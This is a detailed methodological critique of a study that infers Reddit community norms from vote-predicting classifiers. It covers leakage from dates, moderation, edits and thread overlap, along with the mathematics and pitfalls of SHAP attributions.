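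The loss of accuracy is small for such a crude error, but the model may still have relied heavily on the dates. Without the date words, a model can use other features that predict many of the same labels, so its attributions could change a lot while its accuracy hardly changes. Posts that break the rules may also use different words from other posts, so the remaining 0.760 isn't evidence of another leak.

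VASTU doesn't have this exact leak, because its HIGH and LOW comments come from the same nine months. But Goyal and colleagues set one pair of cutoffs per subreddit for the whole period, and traffic may have changed during it. r/PoliticalDiscussion was presumably busier than usual around the US presidential election in November 2016. If scores rose with traffic, more comments from those weeks would be HIGH, and a model could learn to associate election talk with HIGH. Dates could even leak into features that seem unrelated to them, such as VASTU's counts of references to the past and future, because people probably write more about the future before an election than after it.

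Computing the cutoffs separately for each month would remove most of this. Spangher and colleagues went further with a dataset of shared links, ranking each post only against posts from the same subreddit and day.

### Filters and moderators

Goyal and colleagues dropped comments of five tokens or fewer (a token is roughly a word), comments from deleted accounts, official comments by moderators, and comments from accounts whose names looked like bots. Some filtering like this is necessary. Spangher and colleagues built another dataset from r/WritingPrompts, a subreddit where people reply to story ideas with short stories. In that dataset, 1,957 of the low-scoring "stories" and none of the high-scoring ones contained a moderator's removal notice. Balancing the classes by length and deleting duplicates had not exposed this. They now recommend finishing all other cleaning and then listing the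 phrases that best separate the two classes.

The short-comment filter is a milder version of the hypothetical ten-word limit described earlier, so its effect is probably smaller. Researchers could measure it by restoring the short comments and retraining the model.

I would worry more about the comments that moderators removed, which Goyal and colleagues also dropped. The AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.88 above mean that removed posts are fairly easy to recognise from their text, so dropping them takes a particular kind of writing out of the data. Strict communities lose the most comments, mainly their worst ones.

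Deleting comments can reverse the apparent direction of a norm. Suppose a history forum gets 1,000 joking comments. 900 are only jokes, and 2% of those would end up HIGH. The other 100 also answer the question, and 20% of those would end up HIGH. Overall, 3.8% of the joking comments would be HIGH, compared with, say, 10% of the serious ones. If moderators delete every comment that is only a joke, 20% of the remaining joking comments are HIGH, twice the rate for serious ones. A classifier trained on the remaining comments would then learn that the forum favors jokes, because the moderators had removed most of the joking comments that would have scored poorly.

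Removed comments are hard to recover later. On r/WritingPrompts, Spangher and colleagues counted 333,834 removed comments but recovered the original text of only 414. More may be recoverable for VASTU, because Goyal and colleagues chose a period for which earlier moderation research had already collected data. But adding the removed comments back as LOW would mix moderators' decisions with members' votes. It would be cleaner to report the share of removed comments for each subreddit and treat comparisons between strictly and leniently moderated subreddits with caution.

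### Text edited after the votes

An edit leak can matter even when it hardly affects accuracy. In the r/WritingPrompts data, 1,439 of the 48,040 high-scoring stories contain an edit marker, compared with 866 of the 48,040 low-scoring ones. A story with a marker is therefore high-scoring 62% of the time, but so few stories have one that the marker alone gives an AUROC of only about 0.506. Spangher and colleagues left this imbalance in place, but in their joke data they deleted markers such as "EDIT:" and "thanks for the gold", reasoning that these appear only on posts that are already popular.

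This kind of leak may distort attributions more than accuracy. A line thanking readers for an award probably raises a comment's politeness score, which is part of VASTU's prosociality group. Some of the approval attributed to prosocial language could therefore come from commenters reacting to approval they had already received. This wouldn't by itself explain why prosocial language raises predicted approval in the advice communities and lowers it in the gaming ones, unless commenters in the advice communities are much more likely to add such lines.

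The problem could be far worse in a community where the outcome is a specific event. *How to Ask for a Favor* (2014) studied Random Acts of Pizza, a subreddit where people ask strangers for a free pizza. The dataset suits studies of the effect of language because everyone asks for the same thing and a single user fulfils each request. But a requester who later adds "Edit: the pizza is here, thank you!" has written the label into the text. A model trained on the edited text would score very well in testing but be useless for new requests.

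Whether a dataset contains such lines depends on when the text was captured. A copy made one minute after posting has the original words but no meaningful score, while one made a month later has a settled score and every edit. The ideal dataset would pair the early text with the late score. Goyal and colleagues don't say when their source captured the comments or whether they stripped edits, so readers can't infer the size of this leak from the paper. Searching both classes for "edit:" and "thanks for the gold" would give a quick first estimate.

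### Threads and authors in both training and test data

Comments in the same thread share a subject and an audience. In September 2016, for example, news broke that Wells Fargo employees had opened accounts without customers' permission. If an r/personalfinance thread about this reached Reddit's front page, many of its comments could have received high scores, and a classifier trained on some of them would learn to associate "Wells Fargo" with HIGH. It would then do well on test comments from the same thread without learning anything about members' taste.

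A random split makes this kind of overlap likely. Goyal and colleagues used 80% of the comments in each community for training and 20% for testing. If two comments come from the same thread and one is in the test set, the other has an 80% chance of being in the training set. If three come from the same thread, the chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set is 96%. The same calculation applies to people who wrote several of the comments.

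Spangher and colleagues ran into this problem when they predicted which headlines editors would place prominently on a news homepage. Each example included the other headlines on the page, and 99% of the headlines also appeared in the context of another example. With a split that ignored this overlap, the model scored 0.86, compared with 0.75 in an independent estimate that controlled for known confounders. They now treat any result well above such an estimate as leakage until someone shows otherwise.

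The solution is to assign whole threads to either training or testing. Spangher and colleagues did this on r/WritingPrompts by keeping all stories for the same prompt together. They report that, among prompts with at least two stories, knowing the prompt removes 48% of the uncertainty about the label. This figure is probably inflated, because those prompts average only 2.6 stories each. If the labels were coin flips, two stories would get the same label half of the time, so the prompt would appear to remove 50% of the uncertainty, or 31% with three stories. Unless they corrected for this, much of the 48% is due to chance. Grouping by thread is still worthwhile, because it takes little work and prevents real leaks like the one on the homepages.

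Repeated text is a related problem. Removing near-duplicates cut an earlier version of the r/WritingPrompts data from 87,000 stories to 50,000. Regulars on an advice forum may well paste the same explanation into many threads, in which case separating threads wouldn't be enough to prevent leaks.

The effect of author overlap is harder to predict. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, Spangher and colleagues found that their full model did relatively worse on authors it had seen in training, even though a model might recognise a popular regular's style. They didn't track authors on r/WritingPrompts, so nobody can check that dataset for author overlap.

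Goyal and colleagues kept threads separate when they chose example comments for their language model prompts, "to prevent any information leakage". They don't describe any such separation, by thread or by author, for the trained classifiers. Overlap could affect even the simpler models because their inputs include a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents what a comment is about.

It also complicates another of their results. When two fine-tuned small language models were given a description of the community and the parent comment (the one being answered), their AUROC rose by 0.06, to 0.71 and 0.70. This context may have helped the models understand the replies. But the parent comment also helps to identify the thread, so part of the gain could come from recognising popular threads. Testing the models on threads they never saw in training would show how much of the gain remains.

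### Length, format and topic

When the two classes come from different sources, tiny differences in formatting can reveal the label. Spangher and colleagues encountered this problem repeatedly. The table gives the AUROC of a simple text classifier before and after they made the classes look alike.

| Task | What differed between the classes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the finalists in a cartoon caption contest | Curly quotation marks in finalists, straight ones or none in other entries | 0.996 | 0.730 |
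| Pick the stories on an annual best-of list | Live web pages for listed stories, archived copies for the rest | 0.799 | 0.541 |
| Pick the comedy sketches that aired | Fan transcripts for aired sketches, automatic ones for cut sketches | 0.73 | 0.55 |

The caption data needed a second round of cleaning because editors had also tidied the finalists' punctuation. VASTU's two classes come from the same source and went through the same filters, so I don't expect this kind of leak there.

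Length is a likelier problem. High-scoring stories on r/WritingPrompts were originally 1.30 times as long as low-scoring ones, and Spangher and colleagues balanced the classes until the ratio was almost exactly 1. Goyal and colleagues don't describe any balancing by length. A long reply has more room for an encouraging sentence, so supportive wording could predict approval only because members like detailed answers. But if members like length itself, balancing removes part of what they value from the data.

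Topic could matter even more in r/personalfinance. People may offer more encouragement in threads about heavy debt than in threads about index funds, and the debt threads may also attract more readers. Supportive wording would then predict HIGH across the subreddit without predicting it within either kind of thread. VASTU compares each comment with all the others in its subreddit. For their joke data, Spangher and colleagues instead grouped jokes by length, format and topic, and took the top and bottom quarter of each group, so that each joke was compared only with similar ones.

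### How to test a suspected shortcut

Spangher and colleagues use two kinds of statistical test to check whether a feature measures something other than what it is meant to. One kind, the channel test, examines what the feature responds to. In one such test, researchers who doubt VASTU's support score could shuffle the words of each comment and compute the score again. If the new scores still separate HIGH from LOW, the score is responding to vocabulary or length and not to meaning that depends on word order. This isn't necessarily a flaw, since single words like "proud" or "congratulations" may convey a good deal of support.

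Path tests check whether another variable accounts for the link between a feature and the label. Researchers hold that variable fixed, for example by testing whether supportive comments still do better than neutral ones of the same length or from the same month. If the difference disappears, the other variable accounted for it.

To check that these tests work, Spangher and colleagues planted a shortcut by adding a footnote mark to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the unpopular ones. They then wrote two criteria that responded to the mark. One mentioned it explicitly, and the other had a legitimate-sounding name, "typographic closure after the punchline". Each had an AUROC of about 0.70, which fell to 0.50 when the team compared only jokes with the mark or only jokes without it. The tests flagged both of these criteria and none of the 112 that the team considered genuine.

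But the shuffling test missed the planted mark, because shuffling moved it away from the end of the joke, the only place the criteria covered. The statistical tests flagged only 6 of the 68 criteria that the team had classified as spurious. The other 62 classifications depended on a language model's judgment of whether the criterion measured the quality of the work or something about its capture, selection or context. So the audit is good at catching an obvious mechanical leak, but most of its classifications depend on judgment. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that no statistic computed from the texts and labels can settle what counts as spurious. A language model asked whether supportiveness is a real quality of financial advice would rely on prior expectations, as would a researcher who already expects advice forums to value it.

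### How to remove a shortcut

Spangher and colleagues use three remedies:

- They stratify when a spurious feature is present in more than 60% of the items. They train and test within levels of the feature, for example among texts of similar length.
- They strip features that are easy to delete, such as signatures, web addresses and bot notices, from every text before training.
- They residualise for everything else. They predict the model's scores from the spurious variables and subtract the prediction. If a model gives a comment 0.70, and comments of that length posted at that hour get 0.62 on average, the corrected score is 0.08.

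Residualising can remove too much. If supportive people tend to reply early, subtracting the effect of posting time also removes part of any real effect of support. It can also remove too little, because the team's version removes only linear effects.

On r/WritingPrompts, the full model had an AUROC of 0.79. The team listed 70 spurious variables, and as they residualised on more of them, the AUROC fell towards 0.73 and levelled off. Shuffled versions of the variables produced about 15% of the same drop, so most of it was not noise from the procedure. However, the most predictive variables included short paragraphs, blank lines and the number of dialogue marks. Readers may well enjoy dialogue and short paragraphs, in which case the correction removed some information about their taste along with the shortcuts.

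Another of the team's analyses of the same stories suggests that shortcuts remain even though the curve levels off. A classifier that used only timing, including the hour, the year and the story's place in the thread, reached 0.829 and predicted the votes better than the full model did from the text. When the team added timing to the variables it controlled for, the full model's lead over a model based on written criteria shrank from 0.097 to 0.037. The 70 variables had evidently missed most of the effect of timing. The text still seems to carry some information of its own, because the lead was between 0.057 and 0.089 among stories with a similar place in the posting order.

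### Where to start with VASTU

I would start with timing. On r/Jokes, controlling for timing made almost no difference to the full model's lead, but each joke is a separate post. VASTU's comments compete for readers within a thread, as stories on r/WritingPrompts do, so the r/Jokes result may not apply to them. Goyal and colleagues leave timing, rank and thread position for future work.

A baseline that uses only posting time, the number of earlier replies and the depth in the thread would take little compute to train. If it scored well above 0.5, it would be important to recompute ModernBERT's accuracy among comments that arrived at similar points in their threads, because the baseline's score alone wouldn't show whether ModernBERT's 0.74 comes from timing.

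Goyal and colleagues didn't split the data by time, because they considered nine months too short, so comments from the same week can appear in both the training and test sets. The revised paper links to a code repository, where readers can check how the split treats threads, authors and repeated text. Reading the code can't show how much any overlap inflates the results, so the next step would be to retrain the models on a new split that keeps each thread and each author's comments in a single set, then compare the results.

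## Work out what the attribution chart measures

Even with trustworthy labels and a clean split, a researcher still has to infer what members value from the trained model. Goyal and colleagues did this with a chart that gives one number for each feature group in each topic. The table below shows the numbers they also quote in their text. A dash marks a combination whose number appears only in the chart.

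| Feature group | Advice | Gaming | Science | Q&A | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosociality | +0.121 | −0.056 | −0.048 | – | −0.029 |
| Self-focus (words like "I") | +0.098 | – | −0.070 | −0.066 | – |
| Questions | −0.067 | – | +0.036 | +0.049 | −0.035 |
| Readability | – | – | +0.057 | – | +0.059 |
| Cognitive language (reasoning words) | +0.013 | – | −0.023 | – | −0.037 |

Each number in the chart is the average of the signed SHAP values that Goyal's team computed for the test comments, taken over the three subreddits in each topic. They interpret a positive average as evidence that a community values the attribute and a negative average as evidence that the community penalises it. Whether this interpretation is right depends on how they computed the SHAP values.

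### How a SHAP value is calculated

The Shapley formula treats the features as players and the difference between one prediction and the baseline prediction as their joint winnings. Write *v*(*A*) for the model's average output when only the features in the set *A* are known and baseline data fill in the rest. With *p* features, the SHAP value of feature *j* is

φⱼ = Σ [ |*A*|! (*p* − |*A*| − 1)! / *p*! ] × [ *v*(*A* and *j*) − *v*(*A*) ],

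where the sum runs over every set *A* that leaves out *j*. In other words, reveal the features one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change in output at the moment feature *j* appears. With two features there are only two orders, so

φ₁ = ½ [ *v*(1) − *v*(none) ] + ½ [ *v*(1 and 2) − *v*(2) ].

Take the earlier example in which members of r/personalfinance like reassurance that comes with a plan and dislike reassurance that comes alone. A model that had learned this perfectly would make these predictions:

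| | Plan | No plan |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Neutral | 0.50 | 0.30 |

If the baseline data contain equal numbers of all four kinds of comment, the baseline prediction is 0.40. For a supportive comment with a plan, revealing the support first changes nothing, because supportive comments also average 0.40. Revealing it after the plan raises the output from 0.60 to 0.70. The SHAP value of support is the average of 0 and 0.10, or +0.05. The plan gets +0.25 by the same method, and the two values add up to 0.30, the difference between the comment's prediction of 0.70 and the baseline of 0.40.

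However, removing the supportive wording from this comment would lower the prediction by 0.20, four times its SHAP value. A neutral comment without a plan also has a SHAP value of +0.05 for support, because its lack of support raises its prediction. Adding support would cut that prediction from 0.30 to 0.10.

### Why a positive value doesn't mean that more would be better

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. They study attribution methods that, like SHAP, have two properties. The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline (completeness), and in a model without interactions each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's part of the model (linearity). They show that, for flexible enough models, someone who sees only these attributions may do no better than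 random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output.

Completeness can make SHAP values misleading even when a model has only one feature, because that feature's value must equal the prediction minus the baseline. Suppose a model predicts 0.30 for comments with no encouraging sentence, 0.60 for comments with one and 0.50 for comments with two, and the baseline data contain equal numbers of each. The baseline is the average prediction, about 0.47, so a comment with one encouraging sentence gets a SHAP value of about +0.13, even though adding a second would lower its prediction by 0.10.

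The theorem concerns the worst case. It requires a rule for reading attributions to work for every model in a large class, so it doesn't show that SHAP values are misleading for any particular model. It also assumes that the class can represent many piecewise linear functions, as neural networks can. XGBoost's output moves in steps, so the theorem may not strictly apply to it, although the example with encouraging sentences does. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that most attribution methods work for linear models, but they also found failures in the average case, both in theory for a range of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend running the model repeatedly on changed inputs, which answers the question directly.

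### Why the average isn't a slope

Averaging over thousands of comments might seem to smooth out these oddities. With one common kind of SHAP value, it removes the effect altogether.

In a linear model, each feature has a coefficient *b*ⱼ, which is its slope: the change in output when the feature rises by one unit. If the features are filled in separately from the baseline data, the SHAP value is

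φⱼ = *b*ⱼ × (*x*ⱼ − the baseline mean of *x*ⱼ).

The part in brackets averages to zero over the baseline data, so the mean SHAP value is zero whatever the slope. A community that loved supportive wording and one that hated it would both have a mean SHAP value of zero if each served as its own baseline.

The same is true of any model under interventional SHAP, which fills in unknown features by copying them from baseline comments. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) describes this as changing features without regard to how they occur together in the data. The proof has three steps:

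1. Take a comment *x* and a single baseline comment *z*. Let *v*(*A*) be the model's output for a hybrid with *x*'s features in the set *A* and *z*'s features elsewhere. Write φⱼ(*x*, *z*) for the resulting Shapley value. The full SHAP value for *x* is the average of φⱼ(*x*, *z*) over all baseline comments *z*.
2. Now evaluate *z* with *x* as the baseline. Revealing feature *j* used to switch it from *z*'s value to *x*'s, and now it does the opposite, so every term in the sum comes back with its sign reversed. The weights stay the same, because the formula gives equal weight to sets of size *k* and sets of size *p* − 1 − *k*. Therefore φⱼ(*z*, *x*) = −φⱼ(*x*, *z*).
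3. Average over all pairs of comments in the baseline data. Every pair (*x*, *z*) cancels against (*z*, *x*), and a comment paired with itself gives zero. The mean SHAP value is therefore exactly zero for every feature, and for every group of features.

If Goyal's team used interventional SHAP with each community's own comments as the baseline, every number in their chart should be near zero. Small differences from zero could remain because the test comments aren't identical to the baseline comments, and those differences could be larger if the baseline sample was small. A number well away from zero would suggest that the team used a different baseline or a different kind of SHAP value.

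One alternative is to pool the baseline from all 15 subreddits. Suppose a linear model gives supportive wording a slope of 0.5 in every subreddit. If the average comment is 0.4 above the pooled mean for support in r/personalfinance and 0.4 below it in r/Games, the chart will show +0.2 (0.5 × 0.4) for r/personalfinance and −0.2 for r/Games. This makes it look as though r/personalfinance values support and r/Games penalises it, even though the model's slope is the same for both.

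| Slope for support | Community mean minus baseline mean | Number in the chart |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| +0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| +0.5 or −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, a community that dislikes supportive wording gets a positive number because its members rarely use it. In all four rows, the number depends on both how common the wording is and how the model treats it. Cialdini and his co-authors would call the wording's frequency a descriptive norm, but the claim in VASTU is about approval.

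The published numbers allow a partial check of this explanation. If the chart came from one global model and a pooled baseline, each row would add up to roughly zero, because the five topics contain equal numbers of comments. Readability has +0.057 in science and +0.059 in politics, so the other three topics would have to average about −0.039. But Goyal and colleagues describe the effects of readability as "broadly positive", so it seems unlikely that they used this exact combination. Anyone with the full chart can check the other rows the same way.

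### Why path-dependent values can differ from zero

TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for models built from decision trees, has a second variant, called path-dependent, that needs no separate baseline data. When a tree splits on an unknown feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that went down it. The SHAP software library currently defaults to the interventional variant if the user supplies baseline data and to the path-dependent variant otherwise, according to its documentation.

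The proof above fails for the path-dependent variant because the algorithm no longer swaps features between two actual comments. For example, a tree might split first on whether a comment contains a plan and then, if it does, on whether the comment is supportive. The tree gives 1 to supportive comments with a plan and 0 to all others. Half of the comments have a plan, and 80% of those are supportive, compared with 20% of the rest.

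With both features unknown, the output is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If only the support is known, the algorithm still uses a 50% chance of a plan, even though supportive comments usually have one. It outputs 0.5 for supportive comments, which are half of the data, and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.25. Revealing support first therefore changes the average output by −0.15, while revealing it second leaves the average unchanged. SHAP averages these two changes, so the mean value of support is −0.075, even though supportive wording never lowers a prediction in this tree. The mean value of the plan is +0.075.

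The order of the splits and the correlation between the two features produced that negative number. VASTU's features are surely correlated too, since polite comments tend to be supportive. If its chart uses path-dependent values, it could contain similar numbers.

### What to look up in the code

The paper's text names neither the SHAP variant nor the baseline, so it would be premature to say that any sign in the chart is wrong. Anyone who wants to interpret the numbers should look up four things in the released code:

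- Which variant the team used, interventional or path-dependent.
- Which comments served as the baseline, if there was one.
- Whether the explained XGBoost model was trained on one community or on all 15.
- Whether the values are in log-odds or probabilities. The SHAP documentation gives log-odds as the default for an XGBoost classifier. On that scale, +0.121 would move a prediction from 50% to about 53%. On the probability scale it would move it to about 62%.

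A better chart would compare comments within one community. In a linear model, the difference between two comments' SHAP values for a feature is the slope times the difference in that feature, because the baseline cancels. For XGBoost, researchers could plot each r/personalfinance comment's SHAP value for support against its support score and check whether the values rise with the score. They should look at the individual points as well as the trend. In the example with plans and reassurance, the trend would be flat, but the points would form two bands at +0.05 and −0.05, a sign that the effect of support depends on something else.

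### What the chart leaves out

The 11 groups cover only 28 of the more than 80 measured features. For example, Goyal and colleagues scored comments for six prosocial attributes, but the prosociality group contains only agreement, politeness and support, and leaves out gratitude, laughter and donation. Combining three scores can also hide opposing values. If a group's number is the sum of its features' values, +0.15 for politeness and −0.03 for support would give +0.12, nearly the number for advice communities. The chart therefore doesn't show whether r/personalfinance values supportive wording in particular.

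The larger omission is the sentence embedding. XGBoost received it along with the other features, but none of the 11 groups includes it. To test how much each set of features helped, Goyal's team started with embeddings alone, then added prosociality, toxicity, surface features such as readability, and finally word categories from the LIWC dictionary. The largest gain from any addition was 0.01 AUROC, from LIWC. The model could therefore reach most of its accuracy without any of the features in the chart.

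Adding the embeddings first favoured them. If the embeddings and the prosociality score both capture kindness, the resulting gain in performance is attributed to whichever was added first. All five tested configurations include the embeddings, so the results don't show how well the 28 charted features would do alone. An easy way to find out would be to train XGBoost on only those features and compare its AUROC with the full model's.

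The missing embeddings also affect the numbers in the chart. Suppose the embedding indicates that a comment is reassuring, and the model raises its prediction a little too much. Later trees could correct this by giving high prosociality scores a negative effect. In the chart, the community would then appear to penalise prosocial language, even though the model as a whole raises its prediction for such language. Because SHAP values add up to the full difference between the prediction and the baseline, researchers could at least report the embedding's share as a twelfth row.

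Goyal's team says it chose XGBoost for the chart because it was the strongest of the feature-based models. That is true of the global models, but among the local models logistic regression did better, and XGBoost didn't beat it in any of the five topics. Logistic regression's coefficients are also slopes (in log-odds) that don't depend on a baseline. A table of coefficients for each community would have come from a more accurate model and been easier to interpret. The coefficients would still divide credit between correlated features, and they couldn't describe what was learned by the neural networks, which were more accurate than either model.

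Newer methods try to make embeddings readable instead of leaving them out. HypotheSAEs, which Rajiv Movva and his co-authors published in 2025, uses a sparse autoencoder to rewrite each embedding as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. The method selects the features that predict a label, and a language model then describes each one and checks how well the description fits the texts.

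For r/personalfinance, such a method might split "supportive" into narrower features, such as congratulating someone on paying off a debt or telling them that their mistake is common. It could also find "thanks readers for an award", which would reveal a leak that the 11 groups don't show. But it selects features because they predict the label, so posting time could explain its results just as easily as a norm could.

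### Stable attributions can still be wrong

Goyal and colleagues also chose XGBoost because it "produces stable importance estimates". Researchers can check this kind of stability with cross-validation. They divide the data into parts called folds and train one model for each fold, leaving that fold out of the training data. If the models rank the features in much the same order, the attributions are stable.

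Models trained on different folds will agree to some extent because their training data overlap. With five folds, which Goyal's team used for their feature-based models, any two models share three quarters of their training comments. Stable attributions across folds still make it unlikely that the chart is just noise from training. But they don't show that the attributions reflect norms, because every fold comes from the same data and contains the same artefacts.

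In the 2,000 comments described earlier, supportive comments were more likely to be HIGH only because early replies were both kinder and more visible. Any large random subset of those comments will show nearly the same gap, so every fold's model will learn it and every attribution chart will include it. The attributions could therefore agree perfectly across folds even if no member cared about tone.

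SHAP rankings of individual features are also often unstable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, report that the rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets when they retrained models. The cause is correlation between features. If politeness and support carry much the same information, the first trees may pick either one, and the one they pick gets most of the shared credit. In the paper's idealised account of gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost, if two equally useful features have correlation ρ, the one picked first gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the other, or about 2.8 times as much at ρ = 0.8.

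One preprint proves that when two features are interchangeable, no ranking can reflect each model accurately, stay the same after retraining and still put one feature above the other. It recommends averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties where the data can't separate two features. The preprint's broader claims need independent checking because they are unusually ambitious and it misdescribes Bilodeau's theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both. But anyone can test the basic point by retraining a model with a new random seed and comparing the rankings.

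The grouping in VASTU's chart helps with this problem. If credit shifts between politeness and support from one model to the next, their sum changes less than either value alone. Grouping can't help when credit shifts between the prosociality scores and the embedding, which belongs to no group. Averaging over 25 models would reduce that instability too, but all 25 would still learn the advantage of replying early.

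### Can explanations reveal a spurious signal that nobody suspects?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with signals they had planted. They trained image models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photos of dogs after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. They counted a model as spurious if adding the signal to other images made it switch its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time. For comparison, they used models that hardly reacted to the signals.

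When the researchers knew what to look for, attribution maps highlighted the tag in images that contained it, but they did much worse with the blur. The maps also produced false positives. For models that ignored the tag, they were still fairly similar to the map expected from a model that relied only on the tag, with average similarity between 0.41 and 0.81, where two random images score close to 0.

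The team then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog breed model for use. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Participants who saw only predictions gave the model that relied on spurious signals a median rating of 4. Those who also saw attribution maps gave it a median of 3, whether or not they had been told about possible spurious signals. The only group that clearly rejected it, with a median of 2, had been told about the signals and saw a different kind of explanation, which measures how much the model uses concepts a person named in advance.

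Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that the similarity scores are a poor way to judge explanations. In a simulated test of the measure for known signals, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965, while a perfect explanation scored 1.000. Cardozo and colleagues instead trained a classifier to tell from an explanation whether the model behind it was spurious. On new models, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the classifier's accuracy was 72% to 83% for attribution maps, depending on the planted signal, and 80% to 89% for explanations that list influential training examples.

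Both findings can be true because the explanations contain information about spurious signals, but often in a form that people can't see, as Cardozo and colleagues conclude. Their classifier could detect this information because it learned from the explanations of 140 models that the team already knew to be spurious or clean. Nobody has such a collection for models of Reddit votes, though researchers could build one by planting artificial signals in the comments.

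Neither experiment used text, and Adebayo and colleagues didn't test SHAP. They mention a similar study of text by Bastings and co-authors, which found that an attribution method's success depended on the task and the kind of signal. An attribution map could point to the hospital tag because the tag was part of the image. The difficulty is more basic for VASTU because posting time isn't an input to XGBoost, so any effect of it that the model picks up will appear in the chart under wording.

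### Is a sensible pattern more likely to be genuine?

After describing the attributions, Goyal's team concluded that "interpretable patterns" suggest genuine norms. That argument is weaker the more often analysts would also find a sensible explanation for a pattern that doesn't reflect a norm.

Suppose analysts can find a fitting story for 80% of true patterns and for 60% of shuffled ones, in which somebody has secretly assigned the numbers to the wrong communities. If a pattern is equally likely to be true or shuffled, the chance that it is true once an analyst has found a story for it is

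(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 57%.

The story has raised the probability from 50% to 57%. If analysts could explain only 10% of the shuffled patterns, the same story would raise it to 89%. These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for charts like this. The share of shuffled patterns that analysts could explain may well be high, because several of the explanations in the paper would have been easy to reverse.

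For example, questions count against a comment in advice communities, and Goyal's team suggest that this is because people there want definitive guidance. If questions had counted in a comment's favor, they could have said that good advisers ask about someone's income and debts before recommending anything. They explain the positive number for self-focus by saying that personal experience is central to advice. But r/legaladvice, one of the three advice subreddits, discourages personal anecdotes. The person who asked the question probably writes "I" more than anyone else in the thread, and a follow-up such as "I called the bank and they waived the fee" may get upvotes because readers want to know what happened.

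Shuffled patterns are also an easy test. A confounder reflects something real about the community, so it tends to produce a pattern that makes sense. If the first people to reply are kind in r/personalfinance and sarcastic in r/Games, posting time could produce a chart that matches people's idea of both communities. Analysts would probably find a story for such a chart more often than for a shuffled one, which would make the story even weaker evidence of a norm.

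A fairer test is to hide the names and ask people to match the charts to the communities:

1. Make one attribution chart for each of the 15 subreddits, preferably showing slopes instead of mean signed SHAP values, and remove the names.
2. Ask people who know these communities, but haven't read the paper, to match each chart to a subreddit. Someone who guesses will get one right on average and has only about a 2% chance of getting four or more.
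3. Ask another group to do the same with charts that show only how common each kind of wording is in each subreddit.
4. Give a third group charts from models trained on randomly shuffled HIGH and LOW labels, to check that the procedure itself doesn't give away the answers.

If people match the attribution charts to communities no better than they match the charts of common wording, the attributions haven't added anything recognisable about approval. If they do much better, the attribution charts show something specific to each community that informed people can recognise without being told the answer. Even a perfect score wouldn't rule out posting time as the reason for the votes, because regulars might recognise r/personalfinance by its highly voted kind replies even if those replies got their votes by being posted early.

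## Compare attributions across communities

Researchers can also fit the same model in several communities and compare the results. This tests whether the model has learned norms only if the researchers predict in advance which communities should agree and which should differ. Otherwise, they could read either result as support for the theory. If supportive wording predicted approval in r/personalfinance, r/legaladvice and r/DIY (VASTU's three advice communities), they could attribute it to a shared norm, and if it predicted approval in r/personalfinance but disapproval in r/Games, they could say that the norms differ.

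### Agreement from a shared artefact

Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, trained separate models for dozens of subreddits to predict which comments moderators would remove. Each model can score a single word or phrase from 0 to 1 by how strongly it signals removal, which makes the communities easy to compare. The word "mod", short for moderator, averaged 0.68 and scored over 0.9 in 12 subreddits. Kim and colleagues suggest that many communities barely tolerate any discussion of their moderators.

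Their data could produce agreement between communities without any shared norm. The removed comments date from May 2016 to March 2017, but the kept ones date only from October and November 2016. This could cause the same kind of leak as the collection dates described earlier, but in almost every subreddit at once. If people talked about Pokémon Go mostly in the summer of 2016, dozens of separately trained models would rate comments that mention it as more likely to be removed, even if moderators had no objection to it. Complaints about moderators aren't seasonal, though, so the dates probably don't explain the scores for "mod".

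The intolerance may still be weaker than it looks. In 16% of the subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the dataset that mentioned "mod". But the team had balanced the dataset so that moderators had removed half of the comments in it, while they typically remove about 5%. If the 90% refers to the balanced data, the odds of removal on the real site are 9 × (0.05/0.95) = 0.47, a probability of about 32%. That is about six times the usual rate, but most comments mentioning moderators would stay up.

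VASTU doesn't have this date mismatch, but its models could agree for a similar reason if early replies are both kinder and more visible in all 15 subreddits.

### A sign can flip while the norm stays the same

Suppose members of r/personalfinance and r/Games like supportive wording equally. In both subreddits, it raises a comment's chance of being HIGH by 5 percentage points, from 40% to 45% for early comments and from 10% to 15% for late ones. Each subreddit has 1,000 early and 1,000 late comments. As before, early replies in r/personalfinance are kinder than late ones, but in r/Games jokes come first and friendly exchanges come later.

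| | r/personalfinance | r/Games |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive share of early comments | 60% | 20% |
| Supportive share of late comments | 20% | 60% |
| HIGH among supportive comments | 300 of 800 (37.5%) | 180 of 800 (22.5%) |
| HIGH among other comments | 240 of 1,200 (20%) | 360 of 1,200 (30%) |
| Overall difference | +17.5 points | −7.5 points |
| Difference among comments with the same timing | +5 points | +5 points |

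A model given only the wording would learn that r/personalfinance rewards support and r/Games penalises it. VASTU's chart also shows a positive sign for support in advice communities and a negative sign in gaming communities.

These numbers are invented, but timing clearly matters on Reddit. In *VALUESCOPE*, Park, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model for each of 13 subreddits and tested whether it could tell which of two comments had the higher score. Average accuracy was 61.8% with the comment alone, 65.6% with the post's title added, and 73.9% with the posting time added as well. Adding the time improved accuracy more than twice as much as adding the title.

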